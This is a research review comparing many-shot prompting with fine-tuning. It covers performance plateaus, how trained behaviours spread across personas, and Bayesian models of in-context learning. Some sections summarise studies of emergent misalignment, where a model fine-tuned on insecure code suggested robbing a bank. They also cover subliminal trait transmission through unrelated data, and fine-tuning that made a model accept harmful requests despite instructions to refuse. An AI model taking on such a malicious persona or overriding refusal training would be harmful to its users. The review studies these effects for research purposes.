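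Other studies measured performance on tasks. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, concluded that models learn well from a few examples but not from many, and attributed this to the difficulty of combining information across a long context. Most of their tests used mathematics, logic puzzles and games. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) is more useful for separating the possible causes. Its method starts from the keys and values that the demonstrations leave in the cache and improves them by gradient descent, without changing the model's weights. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, its lead over ordinary prompting grew as the number of demonstrations rose from 25 to 50 to 100. For those tasks at least, the advantage of training did not depend on changing the model's weights. It is an open question whether the same is true of a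 persona or a tone.

The evidence for the contrast in behaviour therefore comes mainly from two base models with 7 and 8 billion weights, one dataset and one kind of behaviour. Much larger models with context windows of a million tokens may level off earlier, as the persona results suggest, or so high that fine-tuning can add little.

### Fine-tuning levels off too

Fine-tuning does not improve behaviour indefinitely. The best-known counterexample is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which predates the comparison by Zhao and colleagues. *LIMA* proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which formats to use with users. If that is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough.

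To test this, they fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 65B on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers. Human judges compared replies to 300 prompts and rated the model's as good as or better than GPT-4's 43 per cent of the time. They also tended to prefer its replies to those of Alpaca 65B, which started from the same model and trained on 52,000 examples. The two training sets differed in quality as well as size, so the researchers varied size alone in a smaller model with 7 billion weights. They trained it on increasingly large samples of filtered answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the largest 16 times the size of the smallest, and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its replies from 1 to 6. The average grade did not improve with more examples, but it was half a point higher when the model trained on 2,000 filtered examples than on 2,000 unfiltered ones.

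This doesn't necessarily contradict the rising curve on SkillMix, because the two experiments cover different ranges. For stability, Zhou and colleagues used at least 2,000 examples in their tests on the smaller model, while Zhao and colleagues stopped at 4,000. A curve that rises through the first few thousand examples and then flattens would fit both results. The data also differed, and answers from a single site may become repetitive sooner than examples built from random pairs of skills. An early ChatGPT model grading from 1 to 6 could easily have missed small gains.

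When more examples of the same kind stop changing a model's behaviour, examples of a new kind can still change it. The 65B model had learned only from single exchanges, and in ten test conversations 15 of its 42 replies failed to meet the request. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 longer dialogues, which made up less than 3 per cent of the training set, and trained the model again. This time 1 of 46 replies failed, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 per cent. Developers who plot behaviour against the number of examples therefore need to know whether the later examples resemble the earlier ones. For instance, after many blunt replies about cover letters, another hundred may have no effect, while ten blunt replies about medical questions would.

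Research on tasks gives stronger support to the idea that training keeps helping. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, trained models with 1 to 16 billion weights on translation and summarisation, and found that a power law described the loss on new text well:

loss = A / D^β + E

Here D is the number of training examples, and A, β and E are constants that depend on the task, the model and the method. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, usually gave a higher β than training low-rank adapters, so it gained more from each increase in data. Enlarging the adapters hardly helped.

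This formula has the same form as the one for a true plateau, with E in place of K, but a floor in the loss is not necessarily a failure. Most sentences have several good translations, so even a perfect translator could not give the one in the test set a probability of 1.

The range of training-set sizes matters here too. Zhang and colleagues fitted their law to between 8,000 and 100,000 examples for adapters and between 100,000 and 25 million for full fine-tuning, far more than the behaviour experiments used. *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024) covers smaller sets, with 30 models trained on 200 to 1.6 million examples, again on tasks. A plain power law did not fit these curves, because the loss fell more slowly than the law predicts on small sets and followed a power law only on larger ones. To account for the slow start, the study adds a "pre-learned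 data size" to the formula, representing what the model had already learned about the task. Someone who saw only the first part of such a curve could mistake it for a plateau.

A falling loss does not guarantee better behaviour either. In translation and summarisation, Zhang and colleagues found that lower loss generally went with better scores for the output. But when Zhou and colleagues trained a chat model, its replies improved even as its loss on unseen Stack Exchange answers rose, so they chose when to stop training by reading the replies. A power law for loss is therefore little help in predicting whether an assistant will become blunter.

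### How quickly training can reverse a persona

A persona can also shift after very little training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied models at OpenAI that had accidentally acquired a malicious persona. GPT-4o started to give harmful replies to unrelated questions after training on 6,000 answers containing insecure code. A version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. This spread from a narrow flaw to general malice is called emergent misalignment.

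The researchers then trained the insecure-code model further on correct answers. After 140 examples (35 updates of four examples each), its share of malicious replies had fallen to 0.1 per cent when the new examples were secure code, and to 0.5 per cent when they were sound health advice. Fine-tuning levelled off here about as early as prompting does in some cases, but with almost no malicious replies left to eliminate.

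In a broader set of tests, all the forms of bad behaviour became rarer, but some were still more common after 180 updates than they had been originally. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The persona shifted quickly, but the habit of writing insecure code took longer to change or needed coding examples. Reversing a persona that 6,000 examples have just installed may be easier than installing a new one, because the original training had already taught the model how to behave well.

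In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. The misalignment score stayed at zero until about a quarter of the health advice, or three quarters of the code, was bad. They also tracked a feature inside the network that responds to speech by cruel or immoral characters. They had found it with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into simpler parts. The feature grew more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, so the model was already changing internally before the misalignment score rose.

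### How far a trained behaviour spreads

The second-turn scores showed fine-tuning carrying over to a format that the examples lacked. How far it carries depends on the prompt that accompanies the training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 versions of two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each version learned one of four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' wrong solutions, or cheating on programming tests. It learned this under one of 15 system prompts, and the researchers then tested it under the others. They scored each version's narrowness as

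narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

The goblin habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56 per cent of replies under that prompt and in 39 per cent under other prompts, a narrowness of about 17 points. When the training prompt was more unusual, the habit often stayed limited to that prompt.

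Zhao, Wu and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the one the model has when it receives no special instructions. They think this persona influences every other one, so training that changes it should affect the others too. To test the idea, they measured how much each system prompt changed the model's internal activations before training. Prompts that moved the activations further from the default led to narrower behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

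The correlation could have other causes, so they also intervened. They first used ordinary web text to train a model to answer under an unusual prompt as it would by default. When they then taught it to cheat under that prompt, narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero in one case and from 34.6 to 2.0 in another. They also tested the opposite effect by penalising changes to the model's default replies. This reduced the goblin rate under other prompts from 39 to 4.5 per cent, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 61 per cent. These experiments make a good case that closeness to the default persona affects how far a behaviour spreads, though only in two small models.

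If a developer wants an assistant that is blunt everywhere, this favours training it with no system prompt or a very plain one. It also affects how to read a fine-tuning curve, because a model trained with an unusual prompt could keep getting blunter with more examples under that prompt but not under any other.

An instruction in the prompt can also fail to fully override a model's trained behaviour. In the same study, Qwen3-4B at first accepted no harmful requests. A system prompt telling it to accept them raised the rate to 76 per cent, while fine-tuning raised it to 100 per cent without a system prompt. When told to refuse such requests, the fine-tuned model still accepted 26 per cent. The instructions were a sentence or two rather than a set of demonstrations, so this does not test many-shot prompting.

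Fine-tuning can even pass on behaviour that the examples do not appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which one model is told to show some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then writes something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers sometimes develops the same obsession. Later researchers have questioned how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank adapters, one method of fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI does not publish how that service fine-tunes its models, so outside researchers cannot check whether the same explanation holds there.

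## Why task accuracy often keeps rising where behaviour levels off

In the two base models that Zhao and colleagues tested, instruction following levelled off after 10 to 30 demonstrations. On many tasks with right and wrong answers, accuracy keeps rising up to hundreds or even thousands of demonstrations, so attention does not simply stop working after 30.

### Gains up to thousands of demonstrations

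In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro's translations into Bemba improved almost steadily as they added example sentence pairs to the prompt, up to 997. They also fine-tuned the model on the same pairs, and the two methods improved Bemba translation by similar amounts. Prompting scored 28.3 out of 100 with one pair, 43.3 with 250 and 47.2 with 997, while fine-tuning scored 43.8 with 250 and 47.7 with 997. On Kurdish, where the model started at 39.5, fine-tuning improved more. Between 250 and 997 pairs, prompting rose from 42.7 to 44.0 and fine-tuning from 43.8 to 46.5.

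The other study, *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, mostly covered classification. In one dataset, Banking-77, the model sorts bank customers' questions under 77 labels, such as "top up failed" and "lost or stolen card". The researchers used a version of Llama-2-7B with a window of 80,000 tokens. When they raised the number of demonstrations from 10 to 1,000, accuracy rose by an average of 36.8 percentage points across five datasets. On several datasets with many labels, accuracy was still rising at 2,000 demonstrations. On Clinic-150, which has 151 labels, neither full fine-tuning nor low-rank adapters ever beat prompting with the same number of examples.

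Larger models levelled off sooner. In a test that ran from 50 to 3,000 demonstrations, the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B on Clinic-150 plateaued fairly early. But the number of answers outside the list of labels kept falling after that, so the later demonstrations were still affecting the output.

### Looking up examples or learning the task as a whole

More demonstrations could raise accuracy in two ways. The model could find an example in the prompt that resembles the new question and copy its label, or it could combine all the examples into a general rule for telling the labels apart. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* reports several tests of which matters more.

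In one test, a search program picked the demonstrations most similar to each new question. On Banking-77, picking a single demonstration this way gave accuracy 51.5 points higher than picking one at random. With 1,500 demonstrations, the advantage shrank to 4.9 points. This fits the look-up account, because a random set of 1,500 will usually contain a close match.

In another test, the researchers divided the demonstrations into blocks. Each block could attend only to itself, the first block and two neighbouring blocks, while the new question could still attend to every demonstration. If the model built up a rule by processing hundreds of examples together, this should have greatly reduced its accuracy. But with blocks of 50, the model kept 95 per cent of its normal accuracy on Banking-77, although a demonstration could still draw on up to 199 others.

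With blocks of fewer than 10 examples, accuracy fell almost to zero, which would be surprising if the model were simply looking them up. Accuracy also dropped by 25.7 points when the researchers grouped 1,169 Clinic-150 examples by label. An example apparently becomes useful only after the model has processed it near examples with other labels.

The researchers conclude that long prompts help mainly because they give the model more examples to look up. Their tests support this for the stage at which the model processes the examples. They don't rule out that the model combines many examples later, when it processes the new question and can attend to all of them at once.

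### What a new example can add

If look-up does most of the work, each new demonstration can help in at least two ways. It can introduce a label that the prompt did not yet contain, or it can be a closer match for some future question. Suppose 151 labels are equally common and the developer draws n demonstrations at random. The chance that a particular label is still missing is

(150/151)^n

This is 0.94 after 10 demonstrations, 0.51 after 100 and about 0.001 after 1,000. Even after every label has appeared, a second "lost or stolen card" example can help with a question that is unlike the first example.

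The thirtieth blunt reply adds much less. It may concern a different cover letter, but the score measures only tone, which the first ten replies have already shown. On this explanation, task accuracy keeps rising for longer because later task examples usually contain something new that the score measures, which later behaviour examples mostly lack.

The explanation also implies that accuracy should level off early on tasks the model can already do once it recognises what the task is. Competition mathematics seems to be one of them. When Agarwal and colleagues filled the prompt with problems and human-written solutions, accuracy peaked at about 125 examples and then fell. With solutions the model had written itself, accuracy was about 5 per cent higher and levelled off at around 25 examples. Prompts that contained only problems did as well as or better than those with human-written solutions.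 The examples probably showed the model what kind of work to do rather than teaching it how to solve the problems, much as a few blunt replies show it what tone to take.

### Cases that test the explanation

In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested in-context learning on nine datasets with 4 to 128 demonstrations. Performance on the five datasets they call open-ended tended to improve across that whole range. At first this seems to count against the explanation, since a chat assistant's replies are open-ended too.

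However, these open-ended tasks consist of writing code and translating requests into formal expressions. In SMCalFlow, one of the datasets, a request to find a birthday in a calendar becomes a nested expression that uses a function called FindEventWrapperWithDefaults. No model could guess that name, and each new demonstration may introduce another one. This makes the task resemble classification with a very large set of labels. Zhang and colleagues give the related reason that longer answers contain more to learn from.

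They also compared 128 with 1,024 randomly chosen demonstrations on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba.

| Dataset | What the model has to produce | 128 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMCalFlow | A formal version of a calendar request | 38.2 | 52.7 |
| Break | A question broken into steps | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 61.6 | 55.1 |
| HellaSwag | The most plausible of four endings | 86.6 | 77.6 |

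The explanation correctly predicts which two tasks improved, but accuracy on the other two fell rather than staying flat as predicted. Prompt length alone can't explain the difference, because SMCalFlow examples are longer on average than MNLI examples (54 tokens against 43), yet accuracy rose on SMCalFlow and fell on MNLI.

Sentiment analysis with changed labels is a harder case. Agarwal and colleagues called negative statements "neutral", neutral ones "positive" and positive ones "negative". A few demonstrations are enough to show all three changes, yet accuracy started far below normal and approached the normal level only with many more. The model's confidence in its answers first fell and then rose sharply. The examples contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining, and it took many of them to overcome that. For the same reason, repeated examples of a behaviour might keep helping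 when the behaviour goes against a model's training. A chat model trained to be polite, for example, could need far more examples of blunt replies than a base model does.

Look-up also fails to explain one of the longest rises in accuracy. The model receives 20 binary digits and has to state, at each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Changing a single digit reverses every answer from that point on, so copying from the most similar example would usually give a wrong result. Accuracy still rose almost steadily up to 8,192 demonstrations, where it exceeded that of a small transformer Agarwal and colleagues had trained from scratch on 20 times as many examples, each used once. A long prompt can therefore convey a procedure as well as examples to copy.

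### Limits in newer studies

Task accuracy also levels off eventually. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on the Banking-77 task, using the same number of demonstrations for each label. Accuracy improved until about 50 to 70 demonstrations per label, or 3,850 to 5,390 in total, and then levelled off. Since the first 77 demonstrations already cover every label, the later gains must have come from something else, such as closer matches between the demonstrations and the query.

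The researchers suggest that attention can carry only a limited amount of what further examples add. But the plateau could also partly reflect the model's difficulty with long prompts. If each demonstration takes about 27 tokens, as in the earlier study of the same dataset, 3,850 of them use more than 100,000 tokens of the model's 128,000-token context window.

Upasani and colleagues also varied how they chose the demonstrations. When they picked the demonstrations most similar to each question, 77 worked best and larger sets did worse, while randomly chosen sets held up better as they grew. This is roughly what the look-up account predicts, because once the closest matches are in the prompt, the next closest add little. A Llama model with 70 billion weights did better than the smaller one with a small or moderate number of demonstrations, but its accuracy fell at the largest number. Upasani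 and colleagues call these findings preliminary because most come from one dataset.

Their results on other tasks show the same split between new and familiar material. Extra demonstrations consistently helped the model extract particular facts from documents. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose sharply with the first few examples and then flattened. Gains were small on a standard news translation benchmark but large on Bemba, which the model knew much less well.

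Accuracy follows another pattern when the demonstrations include step-by-step reasoning. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, Upasani and colleagues found that such demonstrations helped the 70B model only up to the fourth, after which accuracy flattened and then declined. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that as the number of demonstrations grew, accuracy on reasoning tasks was unstable and often fell in ordinary chat models, even one with 70 billion weights, but generally rose in reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer.

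One of these reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, improved from 66.2 to 73.1 per cent on geometry as the number of demonstrations increased from 16 to 128. It also wrote 24 per cent less reasoning per problem, perhaps because the demonstrations already supplied some of it. When the researchers switched off the written reasoning but kept all 128 demonstrations, the model scored only 65.8 per cent. On questions about detective stories, however, switching it off made no difference to the model's score.

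Chung and colleagues also tested the look-up account directly. For each question, they built one prompt from the most similar questions and another from the least similar. The prompt with similar questions worked better on Banking-77 but worse on geometry, number theory and detective stories. Two geometry problems can look alike but need different methods, so a worked solution to one can mislead the model on the other. As the number of demonstrations grew, their order also mattered more for reasoning tasks but less for classification. They conclude that reasoning models learn procedures from long prompts instead of matching questions. The behavioural curves in Zhao and colleagues' study come from models that don't write out their reasoning, so a reasoning model might make better use of later examples of a tone or persona.

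### Training models to use more demonstrations

Improvement can level off because later examples contain nothing new, or because the model fails to use what they contain. In *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a way to tell these causes apart for one kind of task. They gave models tables in which each row lists some measurements and a label, and asked for the labels of new rows. They removed the column names so that the models had to work from the numbers rather than general knowledge.

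The comparison is a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines the votes of many decision trees, trained on the same number of rows. MachineLearningLM is the chat model Qwen2.5-7B after further training on about three million artificial tables, using a small low-rank adapter. Early in this training, the model learned from examples that a random forest had answered correctly. None of the test tables appeared in the training data. The numbers below are average accuracies in per cent.

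| Rows in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | MachineLearningLM | GPT-5-mini | o3-mini | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 57.0 | 59.1 |
| 64 | 57.2 | 70.0 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 71.4 |
| 512 | 60.1 | 75.3 | 62.5 | 58.8 | 77.7 |

The random forest gained 18.6 points between 8 and 512 rows, so the later rows contained useful information. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gained only 4.7 points from them and o3-mini 1.8. MachineLearningLM gained 16.9, about twice as much as the Qwen model it started from. The two models have the same architecture, and the adapter changed the weights only slightly. The original Qwen model therefore improved less because it had not learned to use hundreds of numerical examples, rather than because of a fixed limit in its attention mechanism. Further training largely corrected this. Accuracy kept improving in test prompts of up to 131,000 tokens, although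 the training prompts held at most 32,000.

He, Peng and colleagues (2025) report a similar but smaller effect on language tasks in *You Only Fine-tune Once*. They trained models with around 7 billion weights on prompts containing from about 20 to 1,500 demonstrations. They used each answer in a prompt as a training target, so a single prompt gave the model practice at answering after one example, after two, and so on through the prompt. On datasets not used in training, the models scored 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points higher than models trained on prompts with only a few demonstrations, and came close to models fine-tuned separately for each task.

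An update to a commercial model can have the same effect. Agarwal and colleagues asked two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro to plan deliveries by truck and aeroplane. The older version's accuracy rose quickly up to about 10 demonstrations and then levelled off, while the newer version's rose from 42 to 62 per cent as they added hundreds more. Google has not said what changed between the two versions.

None of these experiments involved a tone or a persona, but the same method would work for these. Researchers could train a model on long prompts that demonstrate many behaviours other than bluntness, then test it on bluntness. If bluntness still levels off after 20 example replies, the later replies probably contain little that any model could use in a prompt. If it keeps rising, the original plateau came from how the model had learned to process examples.

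### When prompting generalises better than fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model may keep improving with more examples and still miss conclusions that a prompted model draws from the same data. Lampinen and colleagues found this with descriptions of fictional celebrities and in other tests. In one of the other tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash received 69 pairs of statements about invented things, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and had to judge what followed (here, that all troff are yomp). It did much better with the statements in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them, although fine-tuning did raise it above chance.

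Prompting's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller in a larger set of invented facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, and it nearly vanished for categories with only one fact in the data. A smaller version of the model did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some of these tests, including the logical ones. The experiments covered only the Gemini family and relied heavily on nonsense words, which may have held prompting back. The prompted model's accuracy fell considerably when the celebrities' names were replaced with nonsense.

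Prompting's advantage can also be used to improve fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training documents in its prompt and write down what followed from them, then added these conclusions to the training set. The model fine-tuned on this expanded set often did better than the prompted one. The original documents already implied everything in the added text, but ordinary fine-tuning had not made those implications available to the model.

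In one of their tests, however, the curves followed the same pattern as instruction following. The researchers invented a procedure that resembles taking a derivative, with rules such as turning 5^x into x^5 and "sin" into "meep", and scored each answer by its overlap with the correct one. Prompting scored higher with few examples, but its score hardly changed as the researchers added more, while fine-tuning kept improving. Fine-tuning had some extra help, because the researchers used a separate set of examples to decide when to stop training.

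Each example in this test multiplies two expressions drawn from four families, so a few examples show nearly all the rules. Later examples mostly repeat those rules with different numbers, just as later blunt replies repeat the same tone. The contrast between prompting and fine-tuning therefore extends beyond behaviour, and it may appear wherever a few examples show the whole pattern but a model needs training to apply it reliably.

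## Examples as evidence: the Bayesian account

When a few examples show the whole pattern, a model may need them only to recognise which familiar pattern the developer wants. The Bayesian account of in-context learning develops this idea by treating each example as evidence about a hidden cause of the text. It predicts a plateau because more examples make no difference once the model is certain of the cause.

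The account goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). Most pretraining documents are consistent. A biography keeps giving names, places and occupations, and a reviewer who is curt in the first paragraph is usually curt in the last. Xie and colleagues argue that to predict the next token well, a model has to infer early on what kind of document it is processing. They call this hidden property a latent concept. For behaviour, this would be a style or persona, such as that of a curt expert. Pretraining leaves the model with many latent concepts and a prior for each, which is its weight before the model sees any demonstrations.

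Demonstrations then change the weights according to Bayes' rule:

new weight of a concept ∝ prior × probability of the demonstrations under that concept

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A curt expert is likely to reply "No. It repeats your CV", but a courteous assistant is unlikely to, so this demonstration shifts probability from the assistant to the expert.

Finally, the model's output is a weighted average of what the concepts predict:

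p(reply) = Σ (weight of concept) × p(reply under that concept)

Once a single concept holds nearly all the weight, the output follows it. Xie and colleagues give the example of a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". Both examples pair a name with a nationality, so GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

The weight can shift very quickly. Let r be the average, per demonstration, of the logarithm of the demonstration's probability under a rival concept divided by its probability under the right one. After n demonstrations, the rival's relative weight has changed by a factor of about exp(n × r), so it shrinks exponentially if r is negative. However, a prompt can jump between unrelated examples in ways that ordinary text rarely does. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such jumps are misleading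 evidence. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's predictions still approach the best possible ones as n grows, as long as each example carries more information about the concept than the jumps obscure. The proof also assumes that the model learned the demonstrated concept in pretraining.

They tested this assumption on small transformers trained on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, up to 64, and with the length of each one. When the pretraining documents contained only one concept, extra demonstrations made no difference. Demonstrations of five new concepts didn't work either. So in these models, a prompt could only select a concept they had learned in pretraining. The Stanford AI Lab similarly describes in-context learning as "locating" a concept the model has already learned.

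### A law with a plateau built in

Arora and colleagues turned this argument into a formula for the whole curve. In its simplest form, there are two concepts, one that fits the demonstrations and one that stands for everything else. For the blunt assistant, P+ is the probability of a blunt reply under the curt-expert concept, P− is its probability under the alternative, and ρ is the prior of the curt expert. After n demonstrations, the probability of a blunt reply is

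p(n) = [ρ × (P+)^(Kn+1) + (1 − ρ) × (P−)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ × (P+)^(Kn) + (1 − ρ) × (P−)^(Kn)]

K measures how much evidence the model takes from each demonstration. (It has nothing to do with the K in the power law for a true plateau.) Dividing the top and bottom by ρ × (P+)^(Kn) makes the limit visible:

p(n) = [P+ + R × P−] / [1 + R], where R = ((1 − ρ)/ρ) × (P−/P+)^(Kn)

Since P− is smaller than P+, R shrinks towards zero as n grows, and p(n) approaches P+. The curve therefore levels off at the probability that the best-fitting concept produces the demonstrated behaviour, however many demonstrations are added.

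If P+ = 0.7, P− = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and K = 1, each blunt reply is seven times as likely under the curt expert as under the alternative, so each demonstration multiplies the odds of the curt expert by seven.

| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the curt expert | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Probability of a blunt reply | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

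The curve is flat after five demonstrations, and 300 would leave it at 0.70. The developer's demonstrations are always blunt, but the closest concept the model has is a persona that is blunt only 70 per cent of the time. More demonstrations wouldn't help because the first five have already identified that persona, and demonstrations can't change how often it is blunt.

The other parameters affect how soon the curve flattens, but not the level at which it flattens. If ρ were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the same curve would shift two or three demonstrations later. If K were 0.05, the curve would take 100 demonstrations to reach 0.70. On synthetic data, Arora and colleagues found that K generally rose with the length of each example. Long examples should therefore lead to an early plateau, as the long answers did in the study by Zhao and colleagues.

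A flat stretch at 0.70 can be temporary. Suppose the model also has a concept for someone who is blunt 99 per cent of the time, with a prior of one in ten billion. Each demonstration favours this concept over the curt expert by a factor of only 1.4, so the two become equally probable after about 53 demonstrations. The probability of a blunt reply would stay near 0.70 from 5 to 40 demonstrations, pass 0.84 at 53 and reach 0.99 by 70. On the Bayesian account, a plateau is permanent only if the model has no concept that fits the demonstrations better, or if that concept's prior is so low that no prompt is long enough to overcome it.

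### How well the law fits

Arora and colleagues compared their law with the power law, its bounded version and the logistic curve. Their law's one clear success was in predicting the rest of a synthetic curve from the first 5 per cent, with an average error of 4.9 per cent, against 6.2 for the power law and more for the other two. Given the first 10 per cent, the power law was slightly more accurate.

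On the seven released chat models, the average error was 16.3 per cent for the Bayesian law and between 16.0 and 16.8 per cent for the alternatives. The logistic curve was slightly more accurate than the Bayesian law, and the difference was statistically significant. Errors were much lower on yes/no questions about personas, where the Bayesian law was off by 0.8 to 2.4 per cent for the Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion weights. The logistic curve and the bounded power law were about as accurate on these questions.

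A good fit to the curves therefore can't show that a model uses Bayes' rule, since formulas with no theory behind them fit just as well. Arora and colleagues accept this and conclude only that the behaviour of real models is compatible with a Bayesian interpretation. The advantage of their law is that its parameters have a meaning. Under the Bayesian law, a plateau at 0.70 reflects a particular property of the model, which researchers could try to measure in other ways, while a power law only describes the plateau.

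### A belief model for personas

Bigelow and colleagues, in a paper from 2025 that they revised in 2026, applied the same reasoning to personas and to activation steering. Their model has a target persona and its opposite, and it describes the model's belief in the persona by its log-odds:

log-odds = am + b + γ × n^(1−α)

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds))

Here b is the log-odds of the persona before any demonstrations, and γ sets how much evidence the demonstrations provide. The size of the steering vector is m, and a is the effect of one unit of it. (One intermediate equation in the paper has the signs reversed, which would make the persona less likely with each demonstration. The final model has them right.)

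The exponent 1 − α makes evidence grow more slowly than the number of demonstrations. With no steering (m = 0), b = −4, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of n:

| Demonstrations | 0 | 9 | 25 | 64 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −1.6 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 | 12 |
| Probability of the persona's answer | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99999 |

The probability rises slowly at first, then quickly around 25 demonstrations, where it reaches 0.5, and flattens near 1. If α were 0, every demonstration would count in full and the probability would reach 0.5 after five.

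Steering moves the even point. Bigelow and colleagues interpret a steering vector as a change to the prior, because it adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains. In the example, a vector that adds 2 lowers the even point from 25 demonstrations to about 6, and one that subtracts 2 raises it to about 56. Steering and demonstrations can therefore substitute for each other, and near the even point a small change in either can cause a large change in behaviour.

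To test the Bayesian model, the researchers used five personas that chat models rarely adopt by default. Three were unpleasant character types and two were bleak outlooks, such as believing that life has no meaning. Half of the statements in each set called for "Yes" and half for "No", so a language model couldn't match the persona just by repeating one word. They used 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 demonstrations, and averaged the language model's probabilities over 100 random prompts of each length. They then fitted a, b, γ and α separately for every combination of language model and persona. They also tested traits with a higher prior, such as an interest in science or music, and Agarwal and colleagues' sentiment task with changed labels. The correlations below compare the predictions with results they had left out of the fit.

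| Test | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Low-prior personas | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 |
| Low-prior personas | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 |
| Low-prior personas | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 |
| Low-prior personas | Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 |
| High-prior traits | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 |
| Changed sentiment labels | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 |

The belief model also predicted the even point at each steering strength, with correlations of 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. Llama needed many more demonstrations for the changed labels than for the personas. The Bayesian account predicts this if the prior for "positive means negative" is very low.

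These correlations are impressive for a model with four parameters, but they are weaker evidence about plateaus than they seem. The researchers held out the results for two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and fitted the model to every prompt length at the other strengths. They therefore didn't test whether the model could predict how a curve continues beyond the number of demonstrations it was fitted to.

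The belief model also can't produce a plateau below the ceiling. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of the persona's answer equals the model's belief in the persona. In the earlier law's terms, the persona always gives the matching answer, so P+ is 1. As n grows, the log-odds rise without limit and the probability approaches 1. This fits the personas they tested, which were chosen because they reached the ceiling within 128 demonstrations, so their experiment doesn't test whether a curve that stops at 0.70 has reached its P+.

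### What fine-tuning could change

The Bayesian account suggests that fine-tuning can affect behaviour in two main ways. Fine-tuning can raise the prior of a concept the model already has, or it can change the concept itself, which also changes P+.

The two would look very different in the example of the curt expert. If training on blunt replies raised the prior from 0.01 to 0.5, the assistant would give a blunt reply 40 per cent of the time without any demonstrations and 69 per cent of the time after two. The rate would still level off at 70 per cent, even if training raised the prior to 1. To exceed 70 per cent, training has to raise P+. Gradient descent can do this because it keeps raising the probability of the developer's replies whichever concept is active.

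In the Bayesian account, demonstrations can only redistribute weight among concepts, so they stop having an effect once one concept has nearly all the weight. Fine-tuning can also change that concept, so it keeps having an effect for much longer. For this explanation to hold, researchers would need to show that fine-tuning raises P+ where prompting has levelled off.

Arora and colleagues studied what training changes in small models whose concepts they knew. They pretrained transformers with up to 16 layers on text from five hidden Markov models, simple random processes that served as the concepts. They then fine-tuned each model on text from one of the five and fitted their law to the resulting curves. The amount of fine-tuning text ranged from 1 to 100 per cent of the amount in five passes through the pretraining data. Past a certain amount of fine-tuning, which was greater for larger models,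 the prior shifted abruptly to the concept used for fine-tuning. With enough fine-tuning, the P+ of the other four concepts also fell, so the models were losing knowledge of those concepts as well as giving them less weight.

They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. This lowered the P+ of all the concepts, including the favoured one. The method rewards only relative likelihood, so a model can improve its score by making both texts less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls further.

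Training did not raise the P+ of the favoured concept in either case, although the explanation of the contrast requires it to. But the models had already learned that concept well in pretraining, so P+ had little room to rise. A better test would fine-tune a model on a concept it had learned poorly or not at all. The law's average error also grew with the amount of text used in ordinary fine-tuning, from about 3 per cent with the smallest amount to 11 per cent with the largest, and the rival formulas did no better.

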